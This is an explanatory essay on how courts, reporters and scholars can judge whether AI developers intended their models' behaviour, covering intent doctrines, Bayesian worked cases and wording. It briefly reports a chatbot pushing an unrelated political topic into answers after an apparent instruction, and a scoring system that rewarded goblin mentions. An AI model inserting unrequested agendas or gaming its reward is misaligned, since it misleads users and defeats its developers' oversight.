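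Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, argues that a company's policies and ways of working reveal its intentions, because they are how the company gets things done. This account, which she calls "systems intentionality", doesn't require finding a guilty individual. The facts of *Productivity Partners v. ACCC*, which Australia's High Court decided in 2024, show the appeal of this idea. A college enrolled students in online courses that they paid for with government loans. Despite knowing the risk, it removed two checks that had kept unsuitable students from running up debts, and the court found its conduct unconscionable. We can see what a business is doing when it removes such checks and profits from the result, even if we don't know what its executives were thinking.

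The approach works better for judging how an AI company runs its business than for judging what its model learns. OpenAI's scoring system reliably rewarded mentions of goblins, but nobody would say that OpenAI intended them. A defender of Bant's view could reasonably reply that an unexpected result reveals a company's intentions only if the company sees it and keeps the system anyway. Even then, under *Feeney*, the company might be acting in spite of the result.

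### When nobody can read the model

Some lawyers worry that AI will make intent tests unworkable. *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) describes three kinds of test. "Effect intent" tests concern whether someone meant to bring about a forbidden result, such as a manipulated price. "Basis intent" tests concern a person's reasons for acting. "Gatekeeping intent" tests, such as the one for discrimination by governments, require a bad purpose before a claim can proceed. All three rely on evidence of human thinking, such as emails and testimony. An opaque model provides no such evidence, and its behavior is weak evidence of what its developers intended if they couldn't predict it.

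The problem affects tools that learn from examples, but not all software. In 2022 the EEOC sued iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, alleging that it had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. An applicant had noticed the apparent age limit when she reapplied with a later birth date and got an interview. The company denied wrongdoing and settled for $365,000. A rule like that is effectively a written order, whereas a model trained on past hires might reject the same applicants without anyone having written or wanted such a rule.

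Even then, only one source of evidence is missing. The people who built the model still leave emails, guidelines and test results, and these would show why the screening company's manager released the update even if no engineer could explain a single score. Bathaee's argument is strongest when a system runs with little supervision and its owners have hardly discussed what it might do. For such cases, he proposes basing liability on how transparent the system is, what limits its makers set and how closely they watched it. He rejects strict liability, which requires no fault, because people can't take precautions against results they can't foresee. (A company can still buy insurance or delay a release.)

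Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), think this worry takes intent too literally. They argue that legal intent is a tool for deciding who bears responsibility and has never been a simple report on someone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man had to sell his farm although he said he had signed the contract as a joke, because the buyer reasonably took him seriously. Software can also make binding contracts that no person reviews, because the decision to use the software supplies the intent. So a court can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and assign the consequences to the people or companies behind it.

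Gervais and Nay also discuss Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions. One strategy Ayres and Balkin identify for such cases is to hold actors to a standard of behavior, usually reasonableness, regardless of their purposes.

The functional account is convincing about who should be liable, but it can't establish whether anyone wanted the result. A court that held the screening company responsible *as if* it had intended the gap would be making a policy choice, perhaps a wise one. A newspaper would then be wrong to report that the court had found that the company wanted to exclude Black applicants. Anyone citing a legal finding of intent should check whether the court inferred an actual purpose or only assigned one.

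### Reporters, scholars and critics

A court has to decide a case even when the evidence is unclear, so it needs a rule for how much proof is enough. Suppose everyone agrees there is a 60% chance that the manager wanted the gap. The applicants should win on intent in a civil case, because the claim only has to be more likely than not. In a criminal case, the jury should acquit, because guilt must be proved beyond reasonable doubt. A historian could say that the manager probably wanted the gap and leave the question open, as Kessler did in his fact check of Moses's bridges.

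Reporters can use material that courts often exclude. Caro published what Shapiro told him, but after Shapiro's death a court might well have rejected the story as hearsay. But reporters can't force a company to hand over its emails, the way New Mexico could with Meta. Careful reporters make up for this by looking for documents and second witnesses, and by giving the company a chance to reply.

Defamation law sets a much lower standard than this. In the United States, under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later cases, a public figure who sues over a false accusation must show that the publisher knew it was false or had serious doubts about it. In England, the publisher generally has to prove that the accusation was true or rely on another defense, such as reasonably believing that publication was in the public interest. The same article about a developer's motives could therefore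 be safe to publish in New York and risky in London, and neither result would show that the article was right.

Scholars have more time than reporters, and they can publish their prompts and data so that others can repeat the work. Their usual tests, though, are better suited to detecting effects than motives. A statistically significant gap in a model's behavior is unlikely to be due to chance, but the developer may not have intended it.

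Critics don't need to prove intent before asking a company to explain itself. The pass rates alone would justify asking the screening company for its tests and a date for the repair. If the message leaked, a critic could fairly make the serious charge that the company knew Black applicants were losing out and released the tool anyway. The message wouldn't support calling the tool "racist by design", which would attract more attention but is a claim about purpose.

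### Effects or intent

There is a good case for judging developers by effects rather than intent. A rejected applicant loses the same job whether or not the gap in pass rates was intended. Outsiders can measure pass rates, whereas evidence of purpose is mostly inside the company and may be privileged. An effects test also gives a company a reason to look for gaps, while an intent test can reward ignorance, since a company that never looks for a gap can't have chosen an update because of it.

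Any tool will treat some groups differently, so a test based on effects still requires someone to decide which groups matter and how large a gap is acceptable. For political answers, people don't agree on what neutral would look like. If companies fear liability for every gap, they may adjust their tools by race or sex to equalize the results.

Correcting a racial disparity can itself be intentional discrimination. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because White candidates had done much better than Black candidates and the city feared a disparate impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled that the city had acted because of race, which it could justify only with strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit. The Court also said that an employer may consider fairness to all groups while designing a test. A developer that looks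 for better measures of skill before release is therefore in a safer position than one that raises Black applicants' scores afterward. If developers did overcorrect their hiring models, as one hypothesis discussed earlier suggests, their good motives would not necessarily protect them.

The clearest reason to keep asking about intent is that punishment depends on it. Title VII allows compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination, up to a combined $300,000 per person at the largest employers. For disparate impact, a court can order back pay and changes to the practice. Most people likewise blame someone who set out to hurt them more angrily than someone who made an expensive mistake.

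Intent also matters for choosing a remedy. If the screening company never wanted the gap, it should welcome a fix, and a court may only need to order one and check the pass rates later. If it wanted the gap because a customer liked the results, it has a reason to produce the same results another way after the fix. A court would then also need to watch the people who make the decisions, and perhaps the customer.

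A court can order a company to stop causing harm before deciding what the company intended, as the New Mexico order against Meta shows. A court could likewise order employers to stop using the screening tool because of its effects, and leave the manager's motives until it considers damages.

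## Weighing the evidence: two worked cases

A court can put off deciding what a company intended, but an investigator who wants an answer eventually has to combine the evidence, even when a comparison with other models points one way and a leaked document the other. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives a method. The investigator gives each verdict a starting probability, multiplies it by the probability of the evidence if that verdict were true, and scales the results so that they add up to 100%:

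P(verdict, given the evidence) = P(verdict) × P(evidence, if the verdict is true) ÷ the sum of these products for all three verdicts

All the numbers in the two cases below are illustrative. They are not estimates about any real company.

### A topic that appears everywhere

Suppose a chatbot suddenly starts raising one political topic in answers about recipes and football, then stops a few hours later, much as Grok did in May 2025. Here, "intended" means only that somebody deliberately told the model to raise the topic.

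| | Intended | Negligently permitted | Emergent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Probability of off-topic insertion | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Probability of a sudden start and stop | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Product | 0.0400 | 0.0045 | 0.0012 |
| Result | 88% | 10% | 3% |

(The results add up to 101% because of rounding.) Intent starts with a low probability because most odd behavior in models is probably accidental. But an instruction to discuss a topic could easily make a model bring it up everywhere, while carelessness or an unforeseeable quirk would rarely put the same political topic into a recipe. A sudden start and stop, as in Grok's case, also fits an instruction better than a habit learned in training.

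Off-topic insertion is ten times as likely if someone gave an instruction as it is if someone was careless (0.50 ÷ 0.05). Statisticians call this figure the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the evidence doesn't help us choose between the two explanations.

The 0.02 in the table is the probability of off-topic insertion if the behavior is emergent, not the probability that the behavior is emergent. The two are easy to confuse. In a guideline, ENFSI (2024), a network of European forensic laboratories, tells expert witnesses to report on the probability of their findings under each explanation and to leave the probability of the explanations to the court.

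Multiplying the two rows of evidence assumes that the sudden start and stop adds information once we know about the insertion, but it may not. If a careless change made a model raise one topic everywhere, the change was probably a badly written line in the system prompt, whose effects would also start and stop suddenly. If the timing adds nothing, the products are 0.050, 0.015 and 0.012, and the probability of intent falls to about 65%.

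The 88% is the probability that somebody gave an instruction, with or without the company's approval. An unauthorized employee's instruction would produce the same replies as a chief executive's, so we can't tell from the replies which it was. If we thought beforehand that someone in authority approves six in ten such instructions, we should keep that estimate, which divides the 88% into about 53% for an approved instruction and 35% for an unauthorized one. Under the definition of "intended" used for developers, only the 53% counts. For the 35%, the question is whether the company took reasonable care to stop one person from changing the prompt.

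### A lean that rival models share

Now suppose a chatbot's political answers lean to one side, and tests show that rival models lean the same way, as studies of American chatbots have found. This similarity is the evidence to weigh.

| | Intended | Negligently permitted | Emergent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Probability that rivals share the lean | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
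| Product | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Result | 9% | 28% | 63% |

Rival models are less likely to share a lean if one developer chose it than if it came from training data that developers have in common. Carelessness falls in between, since it can mean either the developer's own mistake, such as using one-sided raters, or a failure to correct a problem that affects all developers.

These starting probabilities suit an early chatbot better than a new one. After years of published studies, a developer could hardly claim that a left lean was unforeseeable. If we shift some of the starting probability from emergence to negligence, giving negligence 0.60 and emergence 0.20, the result is 10% for intent, 62% for negligence and 28% for emergence. The verdict changes from emergent to negligent, but the probability of intent barely changes.

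The result could reverse if an investigator found an internal document telling raters to prefer answers from one side. Many companies with such an aim would never write it down, or would keep the document hidden, so we might put the probability of finding one at 0.30 if the lean was intended. We might put it at 0.01 if the company was negligent and 0.005 if the lean was emergent, since the document could be a rejected draft or one contractor's idea. The products become 0.0180, 0.0018 and 0.0020, and the probability of intent rises from 9% to about 83%. It would fall again if payroll or rating records then showed that nobody used the document.

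### Errors that distort the sums

It is easy to count motive twice. In the shared-lean case, the starting probability of 0.20 might already reflect the fact that most of the company's staff hold the views its chatbot favors. An investigator who later treats those views as fresh evidence that triples the odds of intent would raise the result from 9% to 24% without learning anything new. Similarly, Moses's prejudice is a reason to take the charge about his bridges seriously from the start, but an investigator shouldn't count it again when interpreting the bridges' height.

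Another error comes from how cases are chosen. *Statistics and Serial Killer Nurses* (2021) recounts the case of Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse who received a life sentence for killing patients before a court declared her innocent in 2010. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022) points out that such cases are unusually hard because it is uncertain whether there was a murder, while in most murder trials the only doubt is who did it. Richard Gill, a statistician who worked on de Berk's case, explains in Leiden University's *‘In a normal murder case, you actually have a body’* (2023) that investigators who have only a suspicious cluster of deaths may assume there is a murderer and then look for evidence that fits.

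An odd pattern in a chatbot's answers, like a cluster of deaths, can be an accident. People use these systems billions of times, so some alarming patterns will appear by chance, and those are the ones that reach an investigator. Suppose the starting probabilities for our first chatbot came from past incidents that also attracted attention because a model kept raising strange topics. Those probabilities would already account for the off-topic insertion, so only the sudden start and stop would be new evidence. The products would be 0.08, 0.09 and 0.06, and the probability of intent would be 35%, slightly below that of negligence.

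The remedy is to test the suspicion on evidence that didn't prompt it, such as answers to a different set of questions. Before examining anything, ENFSI recommends writing down the possible findings and how probable each would be under each explanation. If the results are already known, it suggests asking a colleague who hasn't seen them to assign the probabilities.

Leaving out a rival explanation can be just as misleading, because Bayes' rule divides 100% of the probability among the explanations the investigator has listed. The list for the shared lean omits the possibility that the developer knew about the lean, took reasonable care to reduce it and only partly succeeded. Suppose we give this explanation a starting probability of 0.30, reduce the others to 0.15, 0.20 and 0.35, and assume that, if it were true, rivals would share the lean 80% of the time. The probability that the lean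 was emergent then falls from 63% to 41%, and the new explanation gets 35%.

English judges dealt with a similar problem after a fire whose possible causes closely match the three verdicts. According to HSF Kramer's *the burden of proof and competing theories on causation* (2013), both sides agreed that the cause was one of three: a discarded cigarette, an electrical fault in a loose cable or arson by an intruder. The Court of Appeal held that a cause doesn't become probable merely because the others are much less likely, as Inner Temple Library's *Milton Keynes Borough Council v Nulty, decd and others* (2013) records. The judge must also find the case for believing in that cause stronger than the case against it. If carelessness has a probability of 20%, accident 5% and arson 5%, carelessness is by far the most likely of the three, but something else probably started the fire.

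People can also read too much into missing records. Suppose someone investigating the shared lean searches the company's files and finds no instruction to favor one side. On the figures above, a search would find nothing 70% of the time even if the company intended the lean, so the empty search lowers the probability of intent only from 9% to about 7%. A refusal to open the files is usually weak evidence of guilt, because refusal, like other kinds of silence, is common among innocent companies.

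### Why a harmful result looks intended

People may also disagree about intent because they use the word differently. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, the philosopher Joshua Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a short story in which a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new program will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The program goes ahead and harms the environment. Others read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

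The chairman is equally indifferent in both stories, but 82% of readers said he harmed the environment intentionally, while 23% said he helped it intentionally. Knobe found a similar gap in a story about a lieutenant who orders soldiers into or out of the line of fire (77% against 30%). Across both experiments, on a scale that went up to 6, readers gave the harmful characters an average of 4.8 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 for praise.

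The result has held up well. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated the chairman experiment with 7,982 people in many countries and found a somewhat larger effect than Knobe had. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, used a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany and found that 90.5% called the harm intentional and 7.5% called the help intentional. Managers were slightly more likely than others to say the chairman meant the harm. However, Rasouli Manesh, in *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, did not find the effect among 416 Iranian students. Only 26 students read each of the 16 scenarios, but a gap as wide as Knobe's should show up even in groups that small, so the new scenarios may have worked differently.

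Researchers still disagree about the cause. Knobe suggested that people's readiness to blame may affect what they call intentional. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes Uttich and Lombrozo's view that the judgment depends on whether the person broke a norm, moral or otherwise. A chairman who ignores a norm against pollution reveals more about himself than one who happens to do some good. In Edouard Machery's account, one of several that Kirfel and Phillips (2022) list, the chairman chooses to accept the harm in exchange for profit, whereas the help involves no such trade-off.

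Many people probably mean it when they call the harm intentional, rather than saying so only because denying it would seem to excuse the chairman. Lindauer and Southwood supported the second explanation in 2021. They found that readers tended to agree with a statement that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally, but did so knowingly and deserved blame. Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler, in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, suspected that those readers had agreed with the blame and overlooked the denial. They asked 67 people to rank four statements. About 52% ranked first the statement that the chairman acted intentionally and deserved blame, and 21% ranked first the one that blamed him without calling the harm intentional. Two further studies also supported the conclusion that many people mean what they say.

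Knobe's chairman is much like a developer that releases a model knowing it will harm someone. By the definitions used here, the harm is a foreseen side effect, but most readers would apparently call it intentional. A reporter who has shown only that a company knew about the harm in advance should write that it "knew and went ahead", because "intentionally" may lead readers to think the company was shown to have aimed at the harm.

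Investigators can check a judgment about intent by imagining the same evidence with a good outcome in place of the bad one. Suppose a manager's emails show that he knew an update would make a hiring tool reject more disabled applicants, and that he cared only about the deadline. If they had instead shown that he knew the tool would accept more disabled applicants, few people would say he had set out to help them. The emails therefore don't show that he set out to harm disabled applicants, although he deserves much more blame for the harm than he would deserve credit for the help.

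Asking a chatbot for a neutral opinion won't solve the problem. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) tested language models on 80 moral scenarios and found that they too rated harmful side effects as more intentional than helpful ones. Fine-tuning strengthened the tendency in every model tested.

### Hanlon's razor

Hanlon's razor, a popular rule of thumb, supports the opposite approach: "Never attribute to malice that which is adequately explained by stupidity." In *Hanlon's Razor*, Ballantyne and Ditto (2021) interpret "malice" broadly to include self-interest and prejudice, and "stupidity" to include bad information and lapses of attention. They limit the rule to cases where both explanations are plausible.

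The razor is a sensible response to a real bias. Ballantyne and Ditto cite research in which people attributed selfish motives to their opponents without good evidence. In other experiments, people who knew that someone had both a good and a bad motive tended to assume the bad one was the main one. But it doesn't follow that the razor makes judgments more accurate in most disputes, and Ballantyne and Ditto found no research that had tested this.

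The razor works reasonably well in the two worked cases. Carelessness adequately explains a shared lean, so under the razor we shouldn't assume intent, and the calculation supports the same conclusion. Carelessness doesn't explain the sudden political topic nearly as well, so someone applying the razor carefully would set the razor aside. The difficulty with the word "adequately" is that an explanation can seem adequate and still be less likely than the alternative. Suppose intent and carelessness start out equally likely, and the evidence has a probability of 0.9 if the developer intended the behavior and 0.3 if the developer was careless. Given the evidence, intent is three times as likely as carelessness.

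The razor can also mislead people who apply it to one incident at a time. Suppose four updates in a row each move a chatbot's answers toward its owner's opinions. If an accidental change is equally likely to go in either direction, accident is an adequate explanation for any one of them, so someone who used the razor on each update separately would excuse all four. But if an owner who wanted the change would get it 90% of the time, each update multiplies the odds of intent by 1.8, and the four together multiply them by about 10 if the updates are independent.

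Companies may also exploit the rule against assuming malice. Ballantyne and Ditto offer a cynical version for wrongdoers: "Never admit to malice when stupidity will suffice." A developer accused of deliberately slanting a model would usually rather confess to a bug, so its confession is weak evidence of a bug. Many intended behaviors, such as refusals that keep a company out of trouble with regulators, involve no malice in the ordinary sense, so the rule shouldn't stop anyone from calling them intended.

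People who apply the razor in effect start with a low probability of intent. That is often reasonable, but how low depends on the case. English judges have considered whether a serious allegation should always start out less likely than a minor one. In a passage quoted in vLex's *Jonathan Smyth v St Andrew's Insurance Plc*, Lord Nicholls said that courts should take the lower likelihood of serious allegations into account "to whatever extent is appropriate in the particular case". Lord Hoffmann later stressed those words and said that Lord Nicholls was not laying down a rule.

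### The objection that the numbers are invented

Critics could object that multiplying made-up numbers only makes a guess look scientific. A reader who sees "88%" may think somebody measured it, and an investigator who wants a certain verdict can choose the numbers that produce it. This is a serious problem, especially because nobody has a good record of how often past incidents turned out to be intended.

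But an investigator who avoids numbers still has to make the same judgments. Anyone who says a pattern "can't be a coincidence" is assuming coincidence has a very low probability, and readers can't challenge the figure because they never see it. ENFSI accepts probabilities based on an expert's experience when no data exist, and prefers a number to a vague word such as "rare". The expert must explain the basis for the number and should try other values to see how much the result changes.

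For the chatbot that raised one topic everywhere, trying other values gives these results:

| Assumptions | Intended | Negligently permitted | Emergent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 88% | 10% | 3% |
| Timing adds nothing to the insertion | 65% | 19% | 16% |
| Starting probabilities of 0.02, 0.33 and 0.65 | 56% | 35% | 9% |
| Insertion probabilities of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 | 57% | 32% | 11% |
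| Starting probabilities already include the insertion | 35% | 39% | 26% |

Someone probably gave an instruction, unless the investigator took the starting probabilities from cases that were already suspicious in the same way. The table also shows what to check next. The conclusion about the shared lean depends less on the starting probabilities. Even if we start with 50% for intent, 20% for negligence and 30% for emergence, the match with rival models lowers the probability of intent to 29%.

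Investigators can also publish a range. The University of Dundee's *Communicating uncertainty* gives the example of an expert who says that some fibers provide between 10 and 100 times more support for one account of events than for another. A range that wide shows that the expert is giving a rough estimate, and it can still help a jury.

### Choosing the words

Most reports about AI companies will contain no likelihood ratios, so the wording has to show how strong the evidence is. The *ENFSI Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (Champod, Biedermann and colleagues, 2016) notes that ambiguous wording has contributed to miscarriages of justice. It compares an expert who says that a footprint "could have come from" the suspect's shoe with one who says that the findings strongly support the view that it came from his shoe rather than an unknown one. A jury might not notice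 that the first phrase would be true of thousands of shoes.

The phrase "consistent with" has the same weakness. ENFSI treats a statement that injuries are "consistent with" a claw hammer as a mere explanation, because it doesn't compare the hammer with anything else. On ENFSI's sample scale, a likelihood ratio of 2 to 10 is weak support, 10 to 100 is moderate and 100 to 1,000 is moderately strong. Here, the evidence about the sudden political topic gives moderate support for an instruction over carelessness (a ratio of about 27) and moderately strong support for an instruction over an emergent quirk (200). The match with rival models gives only weak support for an emergent lean over an intended one (2.7). A writer should name the alternative each time, because readers may otherwise take "weak support" for one explanation to mean strong support for the other.

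Evidence can "support" a charge without making it "probably" true, because the charge's probability also depends on how likely it was before the evidence. If a charge starts with a 1% chance of being true, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 supports it but raises that chance only to about 17%.

| Wording | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Consistent with" | The behavior could occur if the developer intended it, but nobody has compared other explanations | One chatbot leans left |
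| "Weakly supports" or "moderately supports" | The evidence is more probable under one named explanation than under another | The match with rival models weakly supports an emergent lean over an intended one |
| "Probably" | The conclusion stays above 50% under the assumptions a reasonable skeptic might make | Moses built low bridges to keep buses off his parkways |
| "Almost certainly" | Several independent kinds of evidence agree, and the remaining explanations are far-fetched | Someone intended Grok's replies about South Africa |
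| "Established" | A verified record or an admission covers the exact claim, and no serious doubt remains | Meta's written standards allowed romantic talk with children |

The word "established" suits narrow claims best. Meta's document establishes what the company's written standards permitted, but claims about what Meta wanted call for a weaker word.
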